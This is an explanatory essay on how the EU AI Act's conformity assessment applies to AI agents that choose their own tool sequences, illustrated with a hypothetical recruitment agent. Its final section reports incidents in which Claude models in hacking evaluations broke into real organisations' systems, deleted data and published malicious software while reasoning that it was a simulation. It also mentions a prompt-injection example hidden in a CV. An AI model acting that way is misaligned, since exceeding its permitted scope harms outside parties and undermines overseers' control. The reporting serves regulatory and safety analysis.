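# AI agents that compose their own workflows and the validity of pre-market conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

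## What the EU AI Act checks before sale, and what an agent decides afterwards

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It bans a few uses and puts its strictest product requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. The company that supplies a high-risk system must document it and show that it meets those requirements before anyone buys or uses it. This step, called conformity assessment, comes from EU product-safety law, which has covered lifts, toys and medical devices for decades. AI agents don't fit this scheme well because an agent chooses its tools and the order of its actions only when it runs.

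A hypothetical but ordinary case shows the difficulty. A software company sells a recruitment agent to a retail chain. The chain's recruiter gives the agent the goal of choosing five of 212 applicants for a store manager's job and booking their interviews by Friday. The agent has access to the applicant-tracking system, the staff calendar, email and the chain's personnel database. In the developers' tests, it read the CVs, scored them against the job description and booked the top five applicants. This time, forty CVs arrive as scans that the tracking system cannot process. The agent looks for the same facts elsewhere, finds that eleven of these applicants once worked for the chain, and ranks those eleven on their old appraisals. The interviewers are free only on Thursday morning, so the agent emails its top eight candidates and books the first five to reply.

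The recruiter gets five plausible candidates on time. The agent used only permitted tools and reached the goal it was given. But nobody wrote that sequence down or tested whether it is fair to judge some applicants on old appraisals, or to drop a candidate who was asleep after a night shift when the email came.

This example raises the questions of whether an assessment made before the sale can cover such a run, when later changes to the agent or its tools make that assessment insufficient, and whether the software company, the retail chain or someone independent of both must do the assessing. The answers depend largely on what the Act requires a supplier to prove, which has less to do with individual actions than the example might suggest.

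### How the Act covers agents without naming them

The Act does not define an agent. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, a compliance guide for companies that build agents, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) say the legislature chose this deliberately, defining AI systems by what they do so that it would not have to rewrite the definition whenever architectures changed. They identify five functions that set agents apart. An agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks and orders them. It calls external tools, such as databases, web browsers or other software. It carries out intermediate steps without a person approving each one. It changes things outside itself, for example by sending an email or making a payment. It also adjusts its plan based on the results.

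An AI agent is an AI system that plans, calls external tools and carries out several steps towards a goal with little human involvement between steps. *Runtime workflow composition* is the agent's choice, during a run, of which tools to use and in what order. The resulting series of tool calls and other steps is an *action sequence*.

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with "varying levels of autonomy", that may adapt after deployment, and that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The recruitment agent meets every part of this definition. Nannini and colleagues conclude the same about agents in general, and it is hard to see a serious argument against that conclusion.

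An agent's architecture has almost no bearing on whether it is *high-risk*. An agent can be high-risk under either of two annexes to the Act. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment. Annex I lists product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts, and it covers an AI system that is a product under one of those laws, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party assessment under that law. A customer-service agent built on the same model as a recruitment agent, with the same kind of tool calls, usually falls outside both annexes and is subject to little more than transparency requirements towards the people it deals with.

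Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems from the high-risk category, such as those that only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare for a human assessment. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, and an agent that ranks applicants on their work history very likely does.

The Act divides the duties between two main roles. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses the system under its own authority for non-private purposes. In the example, the software company is the provider and the retail chain is the deployer. If a third company supplied the underlying language model, that company is responsible for the model under separate rules on general-purpose AI models, while the software company is responsible for the agent it built on the model.

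Although the Act covers agents, Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the AI Office (the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act) had published no guidance specifically on agents, autonomous tool use or behaviour that changes at runtime. They conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how an agent acts, as opposed to ordinary variation between runs. The conclusion does not apply to a provider that can detect and reconstruct such changes, and the recruiter's unusual run on Thursday may be ordinary variation rather than drift.

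### From requirements to the CE marking

Articles 9 to 15 hold the essential requirements. The term comes from product-safety law and means results that a product must achieve, as opposed to instructions for building it. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets them out as they stand after this year's changes:

- Article 9: a risk management system that the provider runs and updates throughout the system's life.
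- Article 10: suitable data for training, validation and testing.
- Article 11: technical documentation, which the provider completes before sale and then keeps up to date.
- Article 12: automatic logs of events.
- Article 13: instructions that let deployers understand the output and use it properly.
- Article 14: design that allows people to oversee the system, override it and stop it.
- Article 15: an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, held consistently over the lifecycle.

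The standard in all of these articles is the system's *intended purpose*, meaning the use that the provider specifies, including its context and conditions. None of them requires a list of everything the system will do. Article 9 requires tests before sale against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has fixed in advance. This wording suits agents, because a threshold lets the provider test a sample of runs and draw conclusions about the rest. A duty to examine every sequence of tool calls would keep agents off the market, since four tools and ten steps already allow more than a million sequences (4¹⁰ = 1,048,576), before counting differences in what each call contains. Article 15 similarly requires consistent accuracy and robustness, which an agent could in principle achieve while taking a different path each time.

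An argument from a sample is only as strong as the sample, and tests with readable CVs are weak evidence about a run in which forty CVs are unreadable and the agent looks for substitutes. The provider would also struggle to claim that it could not have anticipated the problem, because Article 9 covers risks that are known or "reasonably foreseeable" and the provider designed the agent to work with a personnel database. Nannini and colleagues sensibly advise agent providers to begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. For the recruitment agent, this inventory would be short. It would have shown that the agent could reach old appraisals, but not that the agent would unfairly use them for only eleven of the 212 people.

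After building the system to these requirements, the provider follows a fixed order of steps. It first writes the technical documentation, whose minimum contents are listed in Annex IV. It then sets up a quality management system under Article 17, with written procedures for design, testing, data, incident reports and handling modifications, the last of which is useful for agents. The system then undergoes the conformity assessment, which Article 3(20) defines as the process of demonstrating whether the system fulfils the requirements. If it does, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity (Article 47) and affixes the CE marking (Article 48).

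After the sale, Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, including, where relevant, data on how it interacts with other AI systems. This post-market monitoring matters more for an agent than for most products because it is the first chance to see the sequences that the tests missed. The Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan. In July 2026, the amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced this with a requirement to issue guidance, including a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The stated reason is to give providers flexibility, but as a result two companies with similar agents may monitor quite different things.

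The provider must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for a period that suits the system's intended purpose, generally at least six months. The documentation of what the agent was supposed to do for the retail chain may therefore still exist long after the logs of what it actually did have been deleted.

### Who carries out the assessment

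For most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, the provider usually assesses its own conformity through a procedure called *internal control*, set out in Annex VI. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that the design process and the monitoring plan match that documentation. Nobody outside the company has to see the agent before it goes on sale, although authorities can later demand proof of conformity.

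The alternative, in Annex VII, involves a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, can ask for more evidence or tests, and issues a certificate if it is satisfied. Afterwards it audits the provider periodically.

| High-risk systems | Who assesses before sale | High-risk duties begin |
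|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and democratic processes | The provider, by internal control (Annex VI) | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, point 1: biometrics | A notified body (Annex VII), unless the provider fully applies harmonised standards or common specifications and chooses internal control | 2 December 2027 |
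| Annex I, Section A: medical devices, lifts, toys and others | Whoever the product's own law prescribes, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Annex I, Section B: cars, aircraft, machinery and others | Whoever the sector's own law prescribes; most of the AI Act does not apply directly | Through the sector's law; for machinery, by 2 August 2028 |

The recruitment agent belongs in the first row, so the software company will assess it without a notified body. Biometrics is currently the only area of Annex III in which notified bodies have a role.

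Under the July amendments, a system that counts as high-risk under both annexes follows the procedure of its product law. A product does not need a notified body merely because it contains a high-risk AI system. If the product's own law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, the manufacturer can still do so. Machinery moved from Section A to Section B. The amendments also affect agents in particular, by giving the AI Office exclusive supervision, with some exceptions, over AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the developer of the underlying general-purpose model. The Commission is responsible for any third-party assessment these systems need. An AI laboratory that built a biometric agent on its own model could therefore have to deal with the Commission instead of a notified body of its choice.

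### Harmonised standards, and the one that exists

The AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" without specifying what an engineer should measure. In EU product law, that detail comes from *harmonised standards*, technical specifications that the European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. For the AI Act these organisations are CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee JTC 21 drafts the standards. The Commission then reviews each finished standard, as its *General FAQ* describes, and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately.

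That publication creates a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they can prove otherwise. Standards remain voluntary, but a provider that does not use them must record under Article 17 what other means it uses to comply, and must defend those means without the presumption.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023. They missed the first deadline, April 2025, and the second, August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the fourth quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. According to Nannini and colleagues, those six can be published after a positive vote in the public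 enquiry, without the usual further round.

One standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, was ready in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it as the first standard in support of the Act. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July and its citation in the Official Journal, which is what counts in law, to 14 October. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, gives October as the month of publication, which fits the citation date. It lists all the other standards as still in development.

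The new standard EN 18286 changes rather little for the provider of an agent, although CEN-CENELEC writes that it "changes everything". It deals with how a company organises its work under Article 17. The standards on risk management, logging, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, data and bias would bear on what an agent does, but none was finished as of late October. A company could therefore run an exemplary quality management system and still have no agreed way to measure whether its agent ranks applicants properly.

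It is also unclear how much the missing standards will help with agents once published. Nannini and colleagues, working from January 2026 drafts, report that the risk management standard requires providers to take a system's autonomy and adaptiveness into account. They also cite The Future Society, a non-profit, which concluded in a report that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Both can be true, because a standard that covers autonomy in general but has nothing specific on tool calls would leave people arguing over whether the presumption of conformity extends to those calls.

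The delay matters more for biometric systems, because their providers may choose internal control only if they fully apply harmonised standards or common specifications. The Commission can write common specifications itself when harmonised standards are not available. Unless standards or specifications cover Articles 9 to 15 by December 2027, every provider of a biometric system will need a notified body.

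Who writes the standards is also disputed. In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, whose office investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The request has some merit in the case of agents, because the Act does not specify what counts as an adequate test of a system that plans its own steps, and in practice a technical committee will decide much of this.

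### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, no provider has to put a high-risk system through the Act's conformity assessment. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, and the rules for Annex III systems were due to start the same day. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of an Annex I product law. The EU said it postponed them mainly because the standards and the national supervisory authorities were late. The postponement covers the classification rules, the essential requirements and the obligations of providers and deployers, including the duty to undergo a conformity assessment.

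Systems that reach the market before those dates get a grace period. If a provider lawfully sells or puts into service one unit of a given type and model in time, it can keep supplying units of that type without a conformity assessment as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. The drafters had identical copies of a fixed product in mind, but the rule also gives agent providers an incentive to launch before December 2027. The exemption may not last them long, because they tend to replace the underlying model often, and a new model looks a lot like a change of design.

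### Legal and evidential validity

A conformity assessment can be valid in two senses. It has *legal validity* while the law allows the provider to keep selling the system on the basis of it, and *evidential validity* while the tests and documents behind it still support what it claims about the system in use.

The Act sets time limits only on legal validity, and only for systems certified by a notified body. Under Article 44, a certificate lasts for the period it states, up to four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems. The notified body can renew it after a re-assessment, each time for up to the same maximum. It must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate if it finds that the system no longer meets the requirements and the provider does not correct this in time. Internal control produces no certificate, so the recruitment agent's self-assessment has no expiry date.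 It stands unless the provider makes a substantial modification or somebody finds that the agent does not comply. A substantial modification is roughly a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

The evidence can become outdated much sooner, even if the provider changes nothing. Suppose the retail chain adds disciplinary records to its personnel database, or a supplier changes what the calendar software returns. The agent and its documentation are the same, but it now composes its workflows from different inputs, and the provider's tests no longer cover the conditions in which it works. Conversely, a certificate may expire on a biometric system that still behaves exactly as it did when the notified body tested it.

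Article 20 connects the two by requiring a provider that has "reason to consider" that its system does not conform to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Failing evidence therefore becomes a legal problem only once the provider has grounds to notice. With a hiring agent, that depends on whether the provider's monitoring picks up a run like Thursday's, in which the recruiter was pleased with the result and had no reason to complain, and the applicants who lost out would probably never learn why.

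## A recruitment agent's technical file, item by item

Before the software company can sell its recruitment agent, it must describe the agent in the technical documentation that Annex IV prescribes. Some critics of the Act think this is hopeless for a system that picks its steps as it goes. A more detailed version of the example, also invented, helps show where they are right.

The company sells a retail chain an agent that screens applicants for entry-level jobs, such as checkout work and shelf stacking. Each task covers one application. The agent reads the application, looks for missing facts, and then either invites the applicant to an interview, proposes a rejection or leaves the case to a recruiter. It has twelve tools. Four handle the application: the applicant database, a document reader for scans, a library of job descriptions and a scoring tool. Another four reach people: email,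 text messages, the interview calendar and a hand-over to a recruiter. The last four bring in further information: web search, the chain's personnel database, a travel-time calculator and a translation service. The agent can make up to ten tool calls per task. It keeps no memory between applicants, and nobody retrains the model on the chain's data.

### Sixty-two billion sequences

With twelve choices at each of ten steps, there are 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, possible action sequences. Including tasks that end early, the total is about 67.5 billion. A company would need almost 2,000 years to test all the full-length sequences at one per second.

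The number of possible sequences doesn't by itself mean that the agent is impossible to assess. A simple program that reads 36 yes-or-no answers from a form can receive 2³⁶, or about 69 billion, different sets of answers, and no one considers it impossible to test. Most of the agent's sequences are absurd, such as ten calendar look-ups in a row. Many others differ only in ways that don't affect the applicant, such as whether the agent calculates the travel time before or after it translates a reference.

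Some claims about the agent hold for every sequence. If the applicant database accepts the status "rejected" only with a recruiter's approval, the agent can't enter a rejection on its own in any of the 62 billion sequences. No such control guarantees fair ranking, so the company can only test it on samples. How large these must be depends on the failure rate the company wants to rule out.

The number of possible sequences is also a poor measure of risk. Removing web search and the personnel database would eliminate many of the ways the agent could treat applicants unequally, but would still leave ten billion sequences, far too many to test one by one. And a single sequence (read the application, search the web, score, send an email) can be harmless or discriminatory depending on what the agent searches for. An assessment therefore depends on whether the company can say what the agent must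 and must not do, and can support this with evidence that covers whole classes of sequences.

### What the company can write under Annex IV

Annex IV has nine points, and the word "all" occurs three times in the text on the European Commission's *Annex IV* page. The provider must describe all the forms in which it supplies the system, include all test reports, and give all relevant information on how planned changes will keep the system compliant. The annex does not require the provider to document all of the system's behaviours, outputs or actions.

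The general description in point 1 starts with the intended purpose. The company can write that the agent screens applications for entry-level retail jobs against criteria that the retailer has confirmed, and that a recruiter approves every rejection. An intended purpose is a class of uses, so this description is complete even though the company can't predict what each recruiter will ask for. Sales statements and promotional material are a bigger concern, because they also count towards the intended purpose. A brochure that promises to "take hiring off your hands" describes a much broader product than the file does.

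Point 1(b) requires the company to describe how the system interacts, "or can be used to interact", with outside software, including other AI systems. This covers anything the agent could reach, even if the company never planned for it. For eleven of the tools, the description is tedious but feasible. The company names each tool and its supplier, and states whether the agent can only read data or also change it. Web search is harder to describe. The company can name the search service and say that the agent opens public pages, but those pages include an applicant's social media account, coverage of a namesake's criminal trial and text written to mislead AI systems. The company has to describe them all as "the public web", which gives little information about what the agent will read.

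Point 2(b), on design, requires the company to describe the system's "general logic". A language model receives the application, the goal and a description of the twelve tools, picks a tool, reads the result and picks again, until it has dealt with the applicant or used up its ten calls. The company can describe this process, but it can't write a rule that predicts whether the agent will respond to a gap in a CV with a web search or a text message. Point 2(b) doesn't require such a rule, because it covers only the general logic. The company will find it harder to describe "what the system is designed to optimise for", which the same point also requires, because it bought the language model from another firm. It knows the goal in its own instructions but may not know what the model's training rewarded. Nannini and colleagues warn that training may have rewarded evading human oversight.

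Points 2(e) and 3 require an assessment of the human oversight measures needed. The company can specify which kinds of action need a person's approval. If a recruiter had to approve every tool call, 300 applications a week could produce 3,000 requests, more than eight hours of work at ten seconds each. The law firm Bristows observes in its analysis of agents under the Act that busy teams approve such requests with little scrutiny. It suggests letting routine actions run with a log, sending more significant ones to a named approver, and requiring sign-off for the most serious or blocking them outright. Nannini and colleagues add that an instruction in the model's prompt is not a security control, so the tool interface should leave out any function the agent must not use. These measures don't establish how carefully a tired recruiter will read a request before approving it.

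The file is weakest on testing. Point 2(g) requires the test procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, any potentially discriminatory impacts and signed reports. The company can report that it ran, say, 5,000 test applications, many of them in pairs that differ only in the applicant's name or age. It can't report what happens in sequences that didn't occur in the tests, and the annex sets no minimum share that the tests must cover. Point 3 is more demanding because it requires accuracy "for specific persons or groups of persons". Suppose the agent searches the web for 30% of applicants with foreign school certificates and for 3% of the others. Its rankings might look equally accurate for both groups, but it is ten times as likely to search for someone in the first group and so risk confusing them with a namesake. A good file would therefore report how often the agent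 uses each tool on each group. Annex IV doesn't mention such a figure, but the company could include it under point 4, which requires an explanation of why the chosen metrics suit the system.

Point 5 requires a detailed description of the risk management system. Because that system is a process, the company can describe who looks for risks, how they rate them and what they do next. It can't list every harm and doesn't have to, but point 3 requires the file to cover "foreseeable unintended outcomes", which include unequal web searches.

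Point 2(f) of the annex, on pre-determined changes, asks for more detail about the future. The company can describe a planned new version of the document reader, the tests it will run and the results that would stop the update. It can't describe a language model that its supplier hasn't released yet. A new order of tool calls doesn't belong under this point, because the system hasn't changed. Nannini and colleagues treat selection from a documented tool catalogue as anticipated behaviour if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it and assessed its risks. Whether the recruitment agent meets these conditions depends largely on how one reads "foresaw", since the company certainly foresaw that its agent would combine tools, but probably not that it would consult old appraisals whenever a scan was unreadable.

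For the monitoring plan in point 9, the company can specify which figures it will collect, how often, and what result will trigger an investigation. It can't yet know what it will find, but the point asks only for the system of evaluation. Bristows advises providers to document the agent's tools, permissions, memory and behaviour as assessed, and to compare the live system with that baseline. It also recommends recording why the agent chose one tool over another, but warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its choice. The company can therefore reliably log that a web search followed an unreadable scan, but it should be more careful when recording why the agent ran the search.

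So the company can answer every point honestly. The wording of the documentation duties seems to fit this agent reasonably well, although Bristows says they were written for systems whose functions are fixed at the time of assessment. But an agent with a complete file may still not comply. The file could truthfully state that nobody knows how the agent treats applicants with unreadable scans. The assessor, who works for the company under internal control, should then ask how the agent can meet Articles 9 and 15.

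### Foreseeable misuse

Article 9 also requires the provider to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use that is not in accordance with the intended purpose but can result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard for Article 9, adopts this definition and adds that misuse can be intentional or unintentional.

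The company can foresee quite a lot. A recruiter might tell the agent to prefer people "who will stay", and the agent might then treat age or childcare duties as signs that someone will leave. A store manager might use the agent to decide whom to promote. An applicant's own AI assistant might send in forty versions of the same application. The company can describe each of these as a class, test some instances and add a warning or a block. It can't list every sentence a recruiter might type, and the word "reasonably" means it doesn't have to.

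The definition does not cover unexpected behaviour by the agent itself. When the agent in the first example ranked eleven former employees on their old appraisals, nobody was misusing it, because the recruiter had asked for exactly the service the company sold. Such behaviour falls under Article 9 as a risk of the intended use. The company therefore can't blame the customer, but it can object that nobody could have foreseen this particular sequence among billions.

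That objection is weaker than it sounds. Twelve tools form only 66 pairs, and an analyst could go through those in a few days, asking what might go wrong if the agent used both tools on the same applicant. The list would include the personnel database paired with the scoring tool, and web search paired with the scoring tool. Some harms arise only from three or four tools and a coincidence, and this method would miss many of them. But a company that hasn't looked at the pairs can hardly call the resulting harm unforeseeable.

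### Whether the Act fits agents at all

Faroldi (2026), of the University of Pavia, makes the most fundamental criticism. In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, he argues that product-style risk assessment needs a stable purpose, a bounded set of misuses and a manageable set of harms with known probabilities, and that agents have none of these. An agent does whatever its user needs, so any accurate description of its purpose is too broad to guide a risk analysis. It chains actions in ways that no developer anticipated, and it changes the probabilities of harm by acting on the world.

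The first argument mostly doesn't apply to the recruitment agent, because the agent has a narrow job. The second applies in part. Faroldi's example is a coding agent, which can do nearly anything a computer can. Leaving aside web search, an agent with twelve tools and no ability to run code can do much less. The third argument is the best of the three. If the agent offers interviews to whoever replies first, its emails change who gets the job. No test on stored applications will show that, because the test doesn't include applicants' replies to the emails.

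Faroldi accepts that risk assessment can work for agents in sufficiently closed settings, and offers two ways to measure the risk. The first is the expected gap between what the agent does and what an ideal agent would do. This is nearly useless for hiring, because nobody knows the ideal shortlist. The second is the sum of the probabilities that the agent will break each of a set of fixed rules. If the recruitment agent contacts someone without permission in 0.2% of tasks and uses a forbidden source in 1%, the sum is 0.012 violations per task, or about 60 in 5,000 applications. This is workable for rules that can be checked against a log, but much less so for "treat applicants fairly". The brief's claim that more careful testing cannot resolve these failures is also in some tension with its recommendation that the AI Office commission a study of whether Article 9 can be meaningfully applied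 to agents now on the market. If the study could find that Article 9 can be applied, the question is at least partly empirical.

The Europe Technology Policy Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) objects mainly to the timing of the assessment. Its brief, *Systemic Risks Associated with Agentic AI* (Bellogín, Giudici and colleagues, 2025), urges policymakers to move from "static, product-focused regulation" to governance that continues while systems run. The accompanying ACM statement, *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025), calls for amendments to the Act and lists persistent operation and adaptive learning among the traits that make agents unique. The recruitment agent has neither trait, because it starts afresh with each applicant. "Static" is also a little unfair as a description of a law that requires risk management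 and monitoring throughout a system's life. The criticism would be stronger if the company gave the agent a memory. After a few months of watching which candidates recruiters approve, the agent might have picked up their prejudices, and the assessment would no longer describe it accurately.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) go through the Act's duties one by one, which makes their case easier to test. They say that the Act tacitly assumes systems with clear bounds at deployment, stable risks and well-defined roles. They argue that accuracy presupposes a correct answer, and that there is none when an agent allocates scarce housing assistance. There is no correct shortlist either, but this is equally true when a conventional program ranks CVs without calling any tools, so the problem lies in using software to judge people and is not specific to agents. The company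 can still measure accuracy on the parts of the task that have right answers, such as whether the agent read an applicant's available hours correctly.

In a shorter article on the same research, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026), in *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, make several further points:

- *Robustness.* They say that the Act treats it narrowly, as a matter of technical redundancy. Article 15(4) offers redundancy only as one option, though. The duty itself is resilience to errors and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, and a batch of unreadable scans is surely one of those.
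- *Data.* They say that the data governance rules presuppose a finite dataset that exists before deployment. Here they seem right. The company can vouch for its training data, but nobody has checked the web page about a namesake that the agent finds on a Tuesday afternoon.
- *Stopping the agent.* A stop button doesn't help once an action is irreversible. This is a good argument for approval before the agent sends a message, which Article 14 permits but does not always require.
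- *Fundamental rights.* The Act's fundamental rights impact assessment excludes private employment systems, so the retail chain need not carry one out. That gap is real, and it would be just as real if the chain used a spreadsheet formula that qualified as AI.

The Future Society, where Gardhouse and Oueslati work, is pessimistic about technical standards but took a milder line in its 2025 research. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on that research, Staes-Polet (2025) presents the Act as covering agents through both its rules on models and its rules on systems, and matches governance measures for agents to individual articles.

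Donnelly defends the Act in *The EU AI Act bends for agentic AI. It need not break*. He thinks its definition of an AI system covers agents comfortably, but that the critics have "the stronger case" on its operational duties. He writes for Enzai, which sells AI governance software and so has an interest in a law that is both demanding and workable. He still argues that many of the duties are flexible. Article 14, for example, requires oversight in proportion to risk and autonomy, and a standard could spell this out for agents as checkpoints, audit trails and limits on what they may do. This works quite well for the recruitment agent, as the tiers of approval show. Donnelly's hardest case, an agent that finds new tools in online registries while it runs, doesn't arise here because the recruitment agent has a fixed set of twelve tools.

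Donnelly's evidence that the Act adapts in practice is less convincing. He cites the Digital Omnibus, but that was new legislation, so it shows that the EU can amend its laws, and it mainly gave high-risk agents more time. He thinks that a move to continuous assessment would need legislation too. Flexible wording also causes problems when companies assess themselves. One provider might read "appropriate level of accuracy" as equal treatment across groups, and another as agreement with past hiring decisions. The second provider's agent could pass by repeating the retailer's old mistakes.

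The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* supports the defenders on the definition, stating that the existing definitions are sufficient to cover agents, but it calls its regulatory considerations "only preliminary". Both sides are waiting for harmonised standards. Donnelly calls them the most promising route, and Gardhouse and Oueslati want them to settle how human oversight, data management and accuracy should work for agents.

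### What the draft standards ask of agents

Anyone can buy the drafts, but the parts that are free to read contain little on agents as such. The risk management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify what level is acceptable. The software company would have to decide how many wrongly rejected applicants are too many, and justify the figure. The draft has separate clauses on foreseeable misuse, system characteristics related to risk, and testing in real-world conditions. DIN, Germany's standards body, opened it for comment until 11 November 2026 (*AI Risk Management*, 2026).

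The logging draft looks more useful. The contents list of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) includes separate clauses on events that indicate potential substantial modifications, events for post-market monitoring, and continual reassessment of which events to log. An agent provider needs all three because it can't know at the start which combinations of tools will matter. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that an international companion standard on logging had reached its final draft. The catalogue entry for its European version, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives a publication date of June 2027.

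A separate draft standard now covers human oversight, and Germany took comments on it until 7 October, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). According to the summary in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft will provide terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. The summary doesn't mention agents or tool calls.

More of the cybersecurity draft is public. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, which sets out cybersecurity specifications, covers corrupted training data, corrupted pre-trained components, inputs meant to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and model flaws. It has a clause of about a page on generative AI, and no heading names agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati complain that the Act's list of attacks leaves out prompt injection, in which hidden text gives an agent new instructions. A CV that contains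 "rank this applicant first" in white letters looks like an input meant to cause a mistake, so the list may be wide enough. But protecting an agent depends largely on limiting what its tools can do, which no heading covers. Nannini and colleagues cite an example from the January working draft, in which an email agent should be allowed to read emails but not to send or delete them. They also caution that they inferred most of what they write about the unpublished drafts from the Act. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft lets a provider use another measure instead, provided it justifies this in the technical documentation.

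The catalogue lists the cybersecurity standard for publication in January 2027, after the most recent target date. Until the Official Journal cites standards on these subjects, point 7 of Annex IV requires the company to describe its own solutions in detail, including how it defines a fair shortlist for the recruitment agent.

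## Tests and incidents in which agents left their expected course

The software company's file for its recruitment agent relies heavily on 5,000 test applications. How much they prove depends on how well tests before release predict what agents do afterwards, and the evidence from 2026 is not very reassuring. An agent can depart from its tested behaviour for at least four reasons:

- *Random variation.* The agent receives the same application twice, and invites the applicant once and proposes a rejection once.
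- *A changed environment.* A tool returns its data in a new format, or can reach something that the testers thought was out of reach.
- *Accumulated memory.* Earlier steps or earlier cases, which the agent keeps in its working context or in stored notes, affect how it handles the next one.
- *A new combination of permitted tools.* The agent takes a route that nobody tried, such as replacing an unreadable CV with an old appraisal.

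Random variation doesn't count as behavioural drift, but the other causes can produce drift if their effects last.

### Four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

The best-documented case happened during testing. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 9 September 2026) examines four incidents in which the company's Claude models broke into the computer systems of real organisations. Anthropic was running "capture-the-flag" exercises, which measure how well a model can hack by giving it a fictional scenario and having it break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of information. The incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

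A misconfiguration had left the exercises connected to the internet. The testers assumed there was no connection, which made other precautions seem less necessary. As is standard in such tests, Anthropic had left off the safeguards against hacking that come with its released models. The prompts stated that there was no internet access but did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. The environment came from an outside evaluation company, which Anthropic had named in July as Irregular. TechSpot reported that a misunderstanding between the two companies led to the error.

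Claude Opus 4.7 used the connection to find a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, then downloaded the company's user records and deleted some data. Claude Mythos 5 used it to publish malicious software in a public repository and later entered a security company's database. An internal research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it identified the system as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an exercise that had become impossible, but the command to do so didn't work, and the model went on to enter an outside system.

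In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept calling the environment a simulation in their written reasoning. By September, it thought it had relied too much on what the models wrote. It now attributes the incidents partly to "biased reasoning", meaning that a model interprets evidence in whatever way favours continuing, and partly to recklessness. One experiment supports this explanation for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each tool output from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to be probable signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions.

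By contrast, Opus 4.7's reasoning correctly identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run, the model acted against the company in about 69% of replays. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading data. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. A sentence in the original prompt specifying which systems were in scope might well have prevented this incident.

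The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls these incidents a problem in the evaluation supply chain, because one partner built all four exercises. This is only partly right, since a sealed environment would have prevented the harm but wouldn't have changed how the models behave when they find a way out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, to which the testers had deliberately given it access.

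### What the earlier tests had missed

Anthropic audits its models for such behaviour before release, but it writes that this auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope.

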